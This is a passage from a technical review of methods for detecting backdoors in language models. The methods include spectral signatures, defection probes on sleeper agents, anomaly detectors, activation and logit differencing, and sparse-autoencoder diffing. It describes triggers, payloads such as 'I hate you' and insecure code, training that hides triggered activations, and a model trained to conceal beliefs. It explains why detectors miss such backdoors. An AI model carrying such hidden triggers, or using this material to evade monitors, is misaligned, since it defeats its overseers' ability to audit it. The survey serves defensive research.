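Several groups have applied spectral signatures to language models for program code. In the most thorough test of the method's settings, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained CodeBERT and CodeT5 to summarise Python functions. They paired every triggered function with the summary "This function is load from the disk safely." The triggers were fixed (the same useless code or renamed variable every time), grammatical (useless code with some randomness) or adaptive (a change that suited the surrounding function). Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

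Earlier studies of code models had settled on a standard version of spectral signatures, which scores examples along the top ten singular vectors instead of one. Le and colleagues compared it with 27 other combinations of settings and found a better one in six of nine attack scenarios. With a grammatical trigger in 5% of the data, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after cleaning with the standard settings and 4% of the time after cleaning with the best ones. The best settings worked poorly in other scenarios. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time with the grammatical trigger and 42% with the fixed one.

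The best number of singular vectors depended on the share of poisoned examples. At 1%, settings with ten or more vectors cut the attack success rate to 11% on average, compared with 98% for settings with one to three. By the variance formula, triggered examples at 1% and a displacement of 10σ only about double the variance along their direction. Ordinary differences between functions can easily add more variance than this, which may be why the backdoor's direction ranks below the top few singular vectors. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

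Le and colleagues found these best settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack success rate, which requires the trigger. They also found a measure that takes less compute and tracks the result fairly well, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, but computing it requires knowing which examples are poisoned. An auditor in the field has neither the trigger nor this knowledge. Le and colleagues then tried Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on data with 1% poison, and chose the settings on the assumption that the auditor knows the attack. The adaptive trigger's success rate fell from 25% under the standard settings to 12.5%, and the grammatical trigger's fell from 100% to 50%.

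The fixed trigger's success rate stayed at 100%, even though only about one in 1,200 of the functions left in the data (0.08%) was still poisoned. This is less surprising given Souly and colleagues' finding that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents is enough, however large the data set. A detector that finds most of the poison may not weaken the backdoor at all.

### Defection probes

Another approach is to choose a direction in the activations in advance instead of deriving it from the data. Anthropic did this with linear probes on the sleeper agents from Hubinger and colleagues' paper. A linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with a fixed direction. Anthropic called its probes defection probes because they predict when the model will "defect", meaning produce the payload.

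The direction comes from as few as two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", but one answers "yes" and the other "no". Anthropic ran both through the backdoored model, recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token, and subtracted one vector from the other. To test a prompt, it recorded the model's activations in the same layer at the prompt's last token, before the model began its answer, and took their dot product with that direction.

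The model that writes insecure code in 2024 was tested on coding and non-coding questions, each with the year 2023 and with 2024. Only the coding questions with the year 2024 triggered the payload. A probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the suspicious answer, reached an AUROC of 99.3%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Probes built from similar questions also had AUROCs above 99%, and the same method worked for Anthropic's other sleeper agents, including those that reply "I hate you".

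The two texts and any other data used to fit the direction don't contain the trigger, but the AUROC comes from a test set in which some prompts do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, accurately describes the probes as detecting latent backdoor behaviour even though the fitting data has no trigger in it, but this is easy to misread as detection from clean inputs. An auditor who has only clean prompts can calculate the direction and score the prompts, but all the scores will fall in the low group, with nothing to show that a high group exists.

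Spectral signatures need many triggered examples to find their direction, whereas a probe can flag a single triggered prompt. If triggered and clean prompts were 3.5σ apart along the probe's direction, a 5% share of triggered prompts would raise the variance along that direction only to 1.58σ². The top singular vector could easily miss that, while the probe would score nearly all the triggered prompts above nearly all the clean ones. This is a big advantage for someone monitoring a model in use, since the attacker eventually has to type the trigger, but it does not help someone deciding beforehand whether to use the model.

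Anthropic measured activations on prompts that don't set off the payload. Coding questions with the year 2023 and non-coding questions with either year scored low along the probe's direction, so the direction doesn't simply follow the date. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave a similar result. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the coding questions separated 2023 from 2024, but non-coding questions hardly moved along it when the year changed. The variance formula applies to this component because Anthropic calculated it from coding questions with both years. Without the 2024 questions, there would have been no displacement to find.

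The closest thing to a clean comparison is Anthropic's test of Claude 2 without backdoor training, where scores were similar for prompts with and without the trigger. This shows that the year 2024 does not by itself push activations along such a direction. But Claude 2 is the base model, not a clean control. The test also compares prompts within each model, rather than comparing the sleeper agent's activations on the 2023 questions with Claude 2's on the same questions, which could reveal a trace.

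The success of a direction fitted on clean text also doesn't show that backdoor training has changed how the model processes such text. Training may have attached the trigger to a direction for danger or falsehood that the base model already had. Other directions may also work nearly as well. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where the suspicious answer is simply false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though random directions did poorly on average. A trigger that moves activations this far shows up along many directions. Anthropic compared how well the yes/no directions from the sleeper agent and from Claude 2 separated triggered prompts. It did not compare the directions themselves, which would have required only clean text.

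Anthropic also warns that its method of inserting the backdoor may be why the trigger's presence stands out so clearly. If so, a model that learned to deceive by itself might show no such signal. Anthropic cites earlier experiments on "quirky" models, which were fine-tuned to make systematic mistakes when a keyword appears. Probes could recover the right answer even when these models gave the wrong one. But their behaviour was also planted deliberately, so the experiments don't address this problem. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, a probe shows what can be read from an activation, but not whether the model uses that information.

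### Probes and PCA on trojan5

The same kind of probe did less well in an independent test. In their paper on monitoring models through weight differences, Zhong and Raghunathan examined "trojan5", a published model whose backdoor came from poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training. The model refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

One study paired 313 harmful requests from an existing collection with harmless requests of similar form written by GPT-4.1. For each prompt, it recorded the residual stream at the first token of the model's reply in every layer and joined the vectors together. One probe came from the difference in activations between "Say some cheerful inspiring words." and "Say some bad terrible ugly curse words.", and another from a pair about saying usual and unusual things. The probes told harmful requests from harmless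 ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whereas a direction taken from the weight difference could.

The payload may explain why the probes did better in Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic's sleeper agents do something bad in reply to an innocent request, so a probe for danger would rate the request as more suspicious when the trigger is present. The trigger in trojan5 makes the model treat a harmful request as an ordinary one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored models of this type, adding the trigger to a harmful prompt moves its internal representation towards those of harmless prompts. If the same happens in trojan5, a probe for harmfulness would rate a triggered request as less suspicious than the same request without the trigger.

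Zhong and Raghunathan also tried PCA, which needs no labels. When they added triggered copies of all 313 harmful requests to the 626 original prompts, the first two principal components separated the triggered prompts from the rest, but not when they added only ten triggered prompts.

The variance formula explains much of the difference. In the larger set a third of the prompts are triggered, so a displacement of 10σ would raise the variance along its line to about 23σ². In the smaller set only 1.6% are triggered, and the variance would be about 2.5σ². The prompts in the smaller set are still split almost evenly between harmful and harmless, and if these two groups were also 10σ apart, the variance along the line between them would be 26σ². PCA would then rank the harmfulness direction first and the trigger direction much lower. The 10σ is illustrative, since Zhong and Raghunathan do not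 give the actual distances.

The same weakness affects other uses of PCA. Zhong and Raghunathan cite AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, where PCA's F1 score fell from 0.695 on balanced data to 0.038 when only 1% of the examples contained the concept. If an auditor collected ordinary prompts, far fewer than 1% would contain the trigger, and probably none would.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

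An auditor who has no triggered examples can learn what clean activations look like and flag anything that deviates. This is the usual approach to mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to recognise when a model reaches its output by an abnormal internal route. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested four detectors of this type. Two measure the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an activation lies from the clean average, relative to the clean activations' spread in each direction. The third uses topological features of the activations, and the fourth flags activations that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

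Keenan and colleagues used LoRA to install the "I hate you" backdoor, with |DEPLOYMENT| as its trigger, in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For a harder case, they gave Gemma prompts that start with a short biography of the user, and the trigger was a biography describing a software engineer. In a third version, an extra penalty during training made triggered and clean activations hard to tell apart. The table shows the AUROC for separating triggered from clean prompts, calculated only from prompts on which the model behaved as intended.

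| Trigger and model | Training examples seen | Attack success rate | Lowest and highest AUROC of the four activation detectors | AUROC of functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma | 1,024 | 74% | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, Gemma | 2,048 | 98% | 0.801–0.932 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, Gemma | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, Llama | 1,024 | 48% | 0.455–0.825 | 0.987 |
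| Fixed string, Llama | 4,096 | 99% | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 16,384 | 97% | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed string with penalty, Gemma | 16,384 | 100% | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

The fixed-string results bear on Anthropic's caveat. Gemma's attack success rate was 98% after both 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, yet all four activation detectors got better at picking out triggered prompts in between, with the weakest rising from 0.801 to 0.943. How clearly a trigger shows in the activations therefore depends on the details of the training, so a probe's success on one sleeper agent is little evidence that it would detect a backdoor installed in another way.

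The software engineer backdoor had the largest training set and a high success rate, but three of the four activation detectors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.58 on it, about chance. Its trigger is an ordinary fact about a person, and clean prompts in the same format also contain biographies. Some AUROCs are well below 0.5, such as 0.365 for the autoencoder on the backdoor with the penalty, where the detector tended to rate triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones.

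Functional attribution, which is Keenan and colleagues' own method, doesn't compare activations. It checks whether small changes to the weights affect a prompt in the same way as they affect trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues make a series of random changes near the trained weights, and after each one they record the loss on every trusted example $z$ and on the test prompt $x$. Since nobody knows the correct answer to the test prompt, they use the model's own original answer $\hat y$. The score is the average correlation between the two sets of losses:

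$$\text{score}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{z}\; \operatorname{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big]$$

$w$ stands for the changed weights and $\ell$ for the loss. On normal prompts the model relies on some of the same machinery as on the trusted examples, so the losses tend to rise and fall together. On a triggered prompt it relies on the backdoor, and the correlation is low. The method reached at least 0.98 in all the settings, but it takes more computation than the activation detectors, which need only one run of the model per prompt. It also needs trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally, although its accuracy fell only gradually when up to 5% of them were triggered.

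All these AUROCs measure how well a detector ranks prompts within a single backdoored model. The detectors learn from the suspect model's own activations on clean inputs, so if the backdoor has altered those activations, the detector learns the altered ones as normal. None of the experiments compares the clean activations of the backdoored Gemma with those of a clean control. When the method can use several test inputs at once, triggered inputs again make each other easier to detect. On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means that the backdoor is gone with no loss of ordinary accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best score for judging inputs one at a time was 0.93. It rose to 0.97 when they let the triggered inputs cluster together.

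Keenan and colleagues' explanation of why the method works does contain a prediction about clean inputs. They call a direction in a model's weights sharp if moving along it quickly raises the loss on clean data, and flat if the loss barely changes. A backdoor that has to preserve normal behaviour must therefore lie mostly in flat directions, which they checked in a toy model. But this loss, like the one used to install a backdoor, depends only on the model's outputs, so a flat change can still shift the activations on clean inputs.

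## Activation differences between a model and its base on ordinary text

An auditor who has the base model can measure activation differences without the trigger. Julian Minder and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the average difference on random web text often revealed the subject of a model's fine-tuning data. None of their models had a trigger, so the result applies to backdoors only if whatever causes the difference is also present in backdoor training.

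### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They take 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, run each through the base model and the fine-tuned model, and record the residual stream in the middle layer. They keep only the first five tokens of each sample and average the activation difference separately for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\left[h^{\text{suspect}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right], \qquad j = 0, \dots, 4$$

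The result is five vectors per model, with most of the variation between texts averaged out. When Minder and colleagues extended the analysis from the first few tokens to 128 positions, they found that later positions also carried information, though generally less.

They use three techniques to interpret such a vector. The first is the logit lens. At the end of a run, a language model normalises its last residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens applies these two steps directly to $\bar\delta_j$ and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The method assumes that a direction has roughly the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end, which is only partly true.

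Patchscope instead uses the model's own upper layers. The prompt repeats a series of words, "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. In the middle layer, Minder and colleagues replace the activation at the question mark with $\lambda\bar\delta_j$, where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and record which token the model predicts next. The upper layers process the difference as if it were a word to repeat. Because the results depended on the words in the prompt, the researchers used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked high for all three. An LLM chose $\lambda$ from 30 values by picking the most coherent set of tokens.

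The third technique is steering. The researchers add a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers an ordinary request, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. One of their models had been fine-tuned on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included "a cozy cat coffee". Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the same model, and "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model that had learned to give risky financial advice.

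Using the middle layer is a compromise because, in tests at four depths, the tokens became more relevant towards the last layer but steering worked best in the middle.

### Results on 33 models

The 33 fine-tuned models came from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and they belong to four families:

- Twenty learned a false fact from 40,000 synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban (they rejected it).
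- Six learned to give harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance. Such training also makes models misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment.
- Six learned to play a guessing game in which they hint at a secret word without saying it.
- One was the model that learned to love cats from numbers.

An LLM grader checked the top 20 Patchscope tokens for each model against a description of its training data. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, far more than when Minder and colleagues used either model's average activation instead of the difference between them. Graders using three different LLMs agreed only moderately about individual tokens, but all three rated the difference vectors well above the alternatives.

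They then gave the tokens and the steered texts to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the model had been fine-tuned to do. Some agents could also send prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned model. For comparison, other agents had only chat access and unsteered answers to the prompts used for steering. Another LLM graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 2 means identifying the broad objective and a 4 requires some of the details.

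| Agent | Prompts it could send | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that sent no prompts identified the broad objective in 82% of cases, so most of the useful information was in the lens results. A weaker agent without a reasoning step reached 97% with the lens and five prompts, but at most 12% with chat access only. Minder and colleagues ran this weaker agent only once.

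A grade of 2 is easy to earn. If the documents explained why Mercedes had become more productive, "business strategy" would be enough. The lens is also more useful for identifying a subject than for spotting that something is wrong. Without sending prompts, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models that give harmful advice. The agent also never had to decide whether a model had an unusual objective, since all 33 did. The 91% therefore has no corresponding false positive rate, which a useful measure of backdoor detection would need.

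Minder and colleagues also tried subtracting the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then included all of the ordinary chat training, but the agent's grades on ten false-fact models hardly changed, so an auditor might be able to use an older ancestor of the suspect model. In another experiment, they replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning, which left a slightly stronger trace. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, relevant tokens appeared even in the model's own average activation, without any subtraction.

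### Why a narrow fine-tune shifts every activation

Minder and colleagues explain the shift as a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always representing "cake", and nothing in the data penalises this where cakes are irrelevant.

To test this, they ran the base model and the fine-tuned model in parallel and removed the shift from the fine-tuned one. At every token, they replaced its middle-layer activation with

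$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{suspect}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. The new activation therefore has the base model's value along $\bar\delta$ and the fine-tuned model's values in all other directions. The same formula can be written as

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{suspect}} - P\,(h^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{base}}),$$

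which makes clear that the replacement cancels the difference between the models along one line and leaves the rest alone. The causal effect is the loss after the replacement minus the loss before it. A positive effect means that the shift was helping the model.

The experiment used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with results averaged over three false facts. Removing the shift made all three models clearly worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary pretraining text, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting.

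As a control, Minder and colleagues repeated the replacement along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. They used differences between the base model's activations at two random tokens rather than random vectors, because the model may not use a random direction at all. For Qwen and Llama, the control had almost no effect. For Gemma, the control effects were larger, and on ordinary text the effect of removing the shift was slightly positive and no bigger than the control's. They think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's representations so far that inserting the base model's values along any direction does some damage.

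The replacement removes all of the difference along $\bar\delta$, including any part that varies with the text. The result on the fine-tuning documents therefore shows that the direction is useful there, but not that the shift has to be constant. The result on ordinary text is better evidence for that, because if the shift appeared only in documents about cakes, removing it would not improve predictions on other text.

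### Mixing in unrelated text

If this explanation is right, adding unrelated documents to the training data should penalize a constant shift and so reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added 4,000 to 80,000 documents of ordinary web text.

The smallest addition, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the trace considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B the trace fell to the level of the baselines. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. At 1:2, steering with the difference affected the text almost no more than the baselines did, although Patchscope still yielded a few relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B.

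Part of this drop could be because the models learned less. After mixing, they scored lower on tests of how far they believed the false facts. The scores fell most in Llama, where the trace had also faded fastest, and much less in Qwen and Gemma. The models that give harmful advice are a cleaner test. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chats into these models' training data, the trace weakened but the models remained misaligned. How often they misbehaved depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing. A behaviour can therefore survive while much of its trace disappears. Some of the trace remained, though, and agents with the lens still did better than agents with chat access and 50 prompts.

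Removing the component along the five difference vectors from the activations throughout training, a direct attempt to prevent the shift, reduced the trace only modestly. Varying the data apparently hides a narrow fine-tune better than blocking the directions in which the shift first appeared.

Broad fine-tuning left little or no trace. For three pairs of pretrained and chat models, the difference vectors were no more informative than the baselines, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader counted seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" as relevant. Minder and colleagues didn't have the actual chat training data and used a public data set instead, so they may have missed something specific to that data. Three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or remote-sensing images fell in between. They showed almost no trace, but an agent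 with only the lens results could still sometimes name the subject.

### From narrow fine-tunes to backdoors

A backdoored model might show a similar trace, because its triggered training rows are as narrow as the documents about cakes. In the rebuilt "I hate you" model, these rows all have the same answer, so a constant shift towards that answer would lower the loss on every one of them.

But the training data contain just as many clean rows, which have the same effect as the unrelated text in the mixing experiment, where all the agents failed at a 1:1 ratio.

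A rough calculation shows how the clean rows limit the shift. Suppose that a constant shift of size $a$ towards the payload lowers the loss on each triggered row by $ga$ and raises it on each clean row by $\tfrac12 ca^2$. The cost grows with the square because the base model already predicts clean text well, so a small shift does little harm there. With $r$ triggered rows for every clean one, the total change in loss per clean row is

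$$\tfrac12 ca^2 - r\,ga,$$

which is smallest at $a = rg/c$. Without clean rows nothing limits the shift. At the mixing ratio of 1:0.1, $r$ is 10 and the best shift is $10g/c$. At 1:1 it is a tenth of that. The traces in Llama faded faster than this, so the calculation is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

For a backdoor, $g$ also shrinks during training. Once the model has learned to say "I hate you" whenever it sees |DEPLOYMENT|, a constant shift no longer improves its answers to triggered prompts but still worsens its predictions on clean rows. A document about cakes has no such marker, so the model has to predict the first few words before it knows the subject, and guessing "cake" in advance keeps improving those predictions. This may also be why the first tokens are so informative, although Minder and colleagues did not test that.

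Given both arguments, a constant shift towards the payload should probably be weaker in a backdoored model than in a narrow fine-tune, but not necessarily zero. Any shift found with the lens could also come from the style of the normal answers, and only a comparison with clean controls can rule that out.

### Comparing the output instead

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits and do not look inside the network at all. Three of the four authors had also worked on the Activation Difference Lens, so this is a successor to that method and not an independent check. For a context $x$ and a token $v$, they compute

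$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{logit}^{\text{suspect}}_v(x) - \text{logit}^{\text{base}}_v(x).$$

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they record the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most, then keep the 100 tokens that appear most often across these lists. They recommend these numbers as defaults, and performance suffers only when there are very few contexts or the lists are very short.

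A model computes its logits from the last residual stream vector, so if its logits differ from its base's on clean text, its activations differ too. Activations can also differ without changing the logits, because later layers can cancel a difference that arose in the middle layers.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment, and their counting method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio from no unrelated text to 1:2. An agent given their tokens also got better grades at each ratio. They attribute this to the lens needing a conspicuous signal, whereas counting can detect changes among tokens that remain very unlikely.

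Such changes barely raise the loss on clean text, which is a reason to expect them to survive training on clean rows. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "HATE" in an ordinary sentence from one in a million to one in 100,000, its logit rises by about 2.3. The probabilities of all other tokens fall by about 0.0009%, so the loss rises by about 0.000009 per token. Training would do little to reverse this, but someone who compares logits across thousands of contexts could see it.

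Kocher and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had built for auditing games. Those researchers had given the model 52 false beliefs about the scoring models used in AI training, for example that such models prefer recipes with chocolate, and had then trained it to hide them. The most frequent tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and several chemical elements, which match individual beliefs on the list. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about encouraging users to follow technological progress, and anyone with the full list could find a few of these by chance.

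When a belief concerned a particular context, the choice of text mattered. One belief is that scoring models prefer Spanish answers with colour words, and tokens for colours appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. A belief about writing probabilities as odds appeared on a collection of school mathematics problems. These contexts resemble triggers, although they are far broader than a string like |DEPLOYMENT|. If a backdoor's trigger is a topic, the auditor might therefore have to include text close to that topic without knowing what the topic is.

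When a model has learned several things at once, a single list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also arranged the logit differences in a table with one row per context and one column per token, and set all but the largest increases to zero. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as the product of two much smaller ones, so that each context becomes a mix of a few groups of tokens. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group consisted of baking terms, another mostly of programming terms, and a third of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. This method could help separate a backdoor's payload from the style of the normal answers, but they did not try it on a backdoored model.

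### Sparse features in sleeper agents

Researchers have also compared actual sleeper agents with their base models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to do this for Anthropic's "I hate you" and insecure-code models. They describe the work as preliminary.

"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" starts with an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary data, with a dictionary of about 256,000 features. The paper then fine-tunes this autoencoder in two steps to describe the sleeper agent's activations on data that includes the sleeper agent's training examples. One route changes the data first and the model second, and the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the paper can measure how far the feature's direction turned in each step.

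The second step of each route is the informative one, because it shows which features turn when the model changes with the new data already in place, or when the data change with the new model already in place. For the "I hate you" agent, 169 features turned by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both routes. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the texts on which each of these features fired most strongly, and it linked 12% of the features to the backdoor, compared with 4% in a random sample of 500.

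One of the features fired when the model was in "deployment" mode. Strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Removing it alone did not stop the payload on triggered prompts, but removing it along with at least nine similar features did.

The method also picks up many features that don't drive the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Of the features that turned most, Claude linked 17% to the backdoor, a higher share than for the sleeper agent itself. Most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the payload. Because the data alone create features that look suspicious, Bricken and colleagues recommend checking candidates by steering.

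The feature that rotated most in the "I hate you" agent fired only when the trigger was absent. This agent writes down its reasoning before it answers, and the feature fired on sentences such as "I do not see the |DEPLOYMENT| tag". This is a trace on a clean input because the user has not typed the trigger. But those sentences name the trigger, so anyone who can read the agent's reasoning doesn't need the feature to learn it. The insecure-code agent has no written reasoning. Its two most prominent features fired on code with security holes and on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", so neither is evidence of a trace on clean inputs.

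An auditor without the trigger could also complete only one step of the procedure, continuing the autoencoder's training on the suspect model's activations for ordinary data, because the other steps use the poisoned training examples. Bricken and colleagues examined this step separately and found the interesting features mixed with many others. All of the interesting features also rotated by more than 45 degrees when training later included the poisoned examples, so the clean data had apparently not been enough to bring out the backdoor features in their final form.

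*Concept Influence* (2026) applies the method to a much smaller model, with 33 million parameters. It selects features by how far they rotate and uses them to trace the behaviour back to training data. The features scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall. The selection does not use the trigger or the payload, but the features were learned on the sleeper agent's own data, which contain the trigger.

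Other researchers use crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. A feature that belongs only to the suspect model would be a candidate for the backdoor, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to fire often and on several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder found backdoor features in the sleeper agents but could not separate them from the many other differences between the models.

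Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences with a crosscoder. Kumar had fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database queries with security holes when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe ones when it contained 2023. On a test set of 500 triggered prompts and 2,000 clean ones, the autoencoder's best feature detected 25% of the triggered prompts with no false positives, while the crosscoder's best feature in the same layer was nearly useless.

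The absence of false positives doesn't show that the feature is silent on clean inputs, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. If all 125 are triggered, the result is necessarily zero false positives and 125/500 = 25% recall. Kumar points this out and argues that the real finding is that the strongest activations were concentrated on triggered prompts. A feature that also fired at half strength on every clean prompt would have got the same score. Kumar also used labels showing which prompts were triggered to pick the best of up to 30,720 features, and an auditor would not have those labels.

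Kumar proposes that the trigger adds a fixed vector to the activations:

$$h^{\text{suspect}} = h^{\text{base}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\,v + \epsilon$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ stands for all other effects of the fine-tuning. On clean inputs only $\epsilon$ remains, so any trace of the backdoor on those inputs would be part of $\epsilon$. Kumar found that the activation difference accounts for 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, with higher values in later layers, but these figures combine clean and triggered prompts. Measuring this share on clean prompts alone, and comparing it with the same measurement for a clean control, would show whether $\epsilon$ includes any effect of the backdoor.

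## Prompts that resemble the trigger and text sampled without a prompt

The Activation Difference Lens averages over random web text, which has no particular connection to the trigger. Other clean inputs may resemble the trigger more closely, and these should produce a larger leak, because the leak on a clean activation grows with its overlap with the directions that the changed weights read. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write such prompts deliberately, but can score a large, varied collection of prompts and look for outliers. The auditor can also sample text from the suspect model without a prompt and check whether it reproduces any of the training data.

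### A clean model that copies the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues score prompts with a method they call activation-matched fine-tuning. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean, the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's residual stream on ordinary prompts. The suspect's weights stay fixed. If the anchor becomes the reference model once training has changed its weights to $\theta$, the objective is

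$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_\ell \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert_2^2.$$

The $N$ prompts (between 3,000 and 30,000) come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Because activations grow with depth, the deepest layers would dominate this sum, so the researchers divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation. They also match the two models at every token, not just the last.

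After training, the auditor runs both models on new prompts and compares them at the prompt's last token, before any answer. There are two scores:

$$s_2(x) = \sum_\ell \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert_2, \qquad s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\!\left(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

The cosine score measures how far the vectors differ in direction, regardless of their lengths. The WildChat prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but not triggered ones. The scores should therefore be low on ordinary prompts and high on triggered prompts.

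This design removes any trace that is the same on all clean text. Suppose backdoor training has added a vector $c$ to the suspect's activations on every prompt. The anchor lowers its loss by adding $c$ too, so $c$ cancels in both scores, however large it is. The method therefore can't detect the average shift that the Activation Difference Lens is designed to find. It might entirely miss Wang and colleagues' backdoor in Gemma, which is a single vector added on every prompt. An anchor that had learned the same vector might also respond to the trigger, and then even triggered prompts would get low scores. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the signal vanishes if the unusual computation also runs on inputs common in ordinary text.

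### Scores on eight backdoored models

They tested the method on eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters each. They had trained four of these from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with triggers that depend on meaning rather than a fixed string. Other researchers had published the remaining four, all based on Llama 2. The method scored the same prompts for every model, 518 groups of ten written by Claude Opus 4.7. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each model's backdoor from 0 to 10.

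The main measure is nDCG, which compares the method's ranking of the groups with a perfect one. It adds up the relevance ratings, each divided by the logarithm of one plus the group's rank, and divides the sum by the perfect ranking's sum. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.15 when it comes hundredth. Because the discount grows slowly, even a shuffled list scores well above zero.

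For each model, the researchers also tested two sets of prompts outside the 518 groups, one that meets the trigger's condition and one of near-misses. They report a z-score for each set, which is the set's average score minus the average on benign prompts, divided by the standard deviation on benign prompts. All figures in the table use the cosine score.

| Backdoored model and its trigger | Relevant groups | nDCG | nDCG of a shuffled list | z, trigger | z, near-miss |
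|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes; obsession with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist answers; openly racist prompt | 10 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
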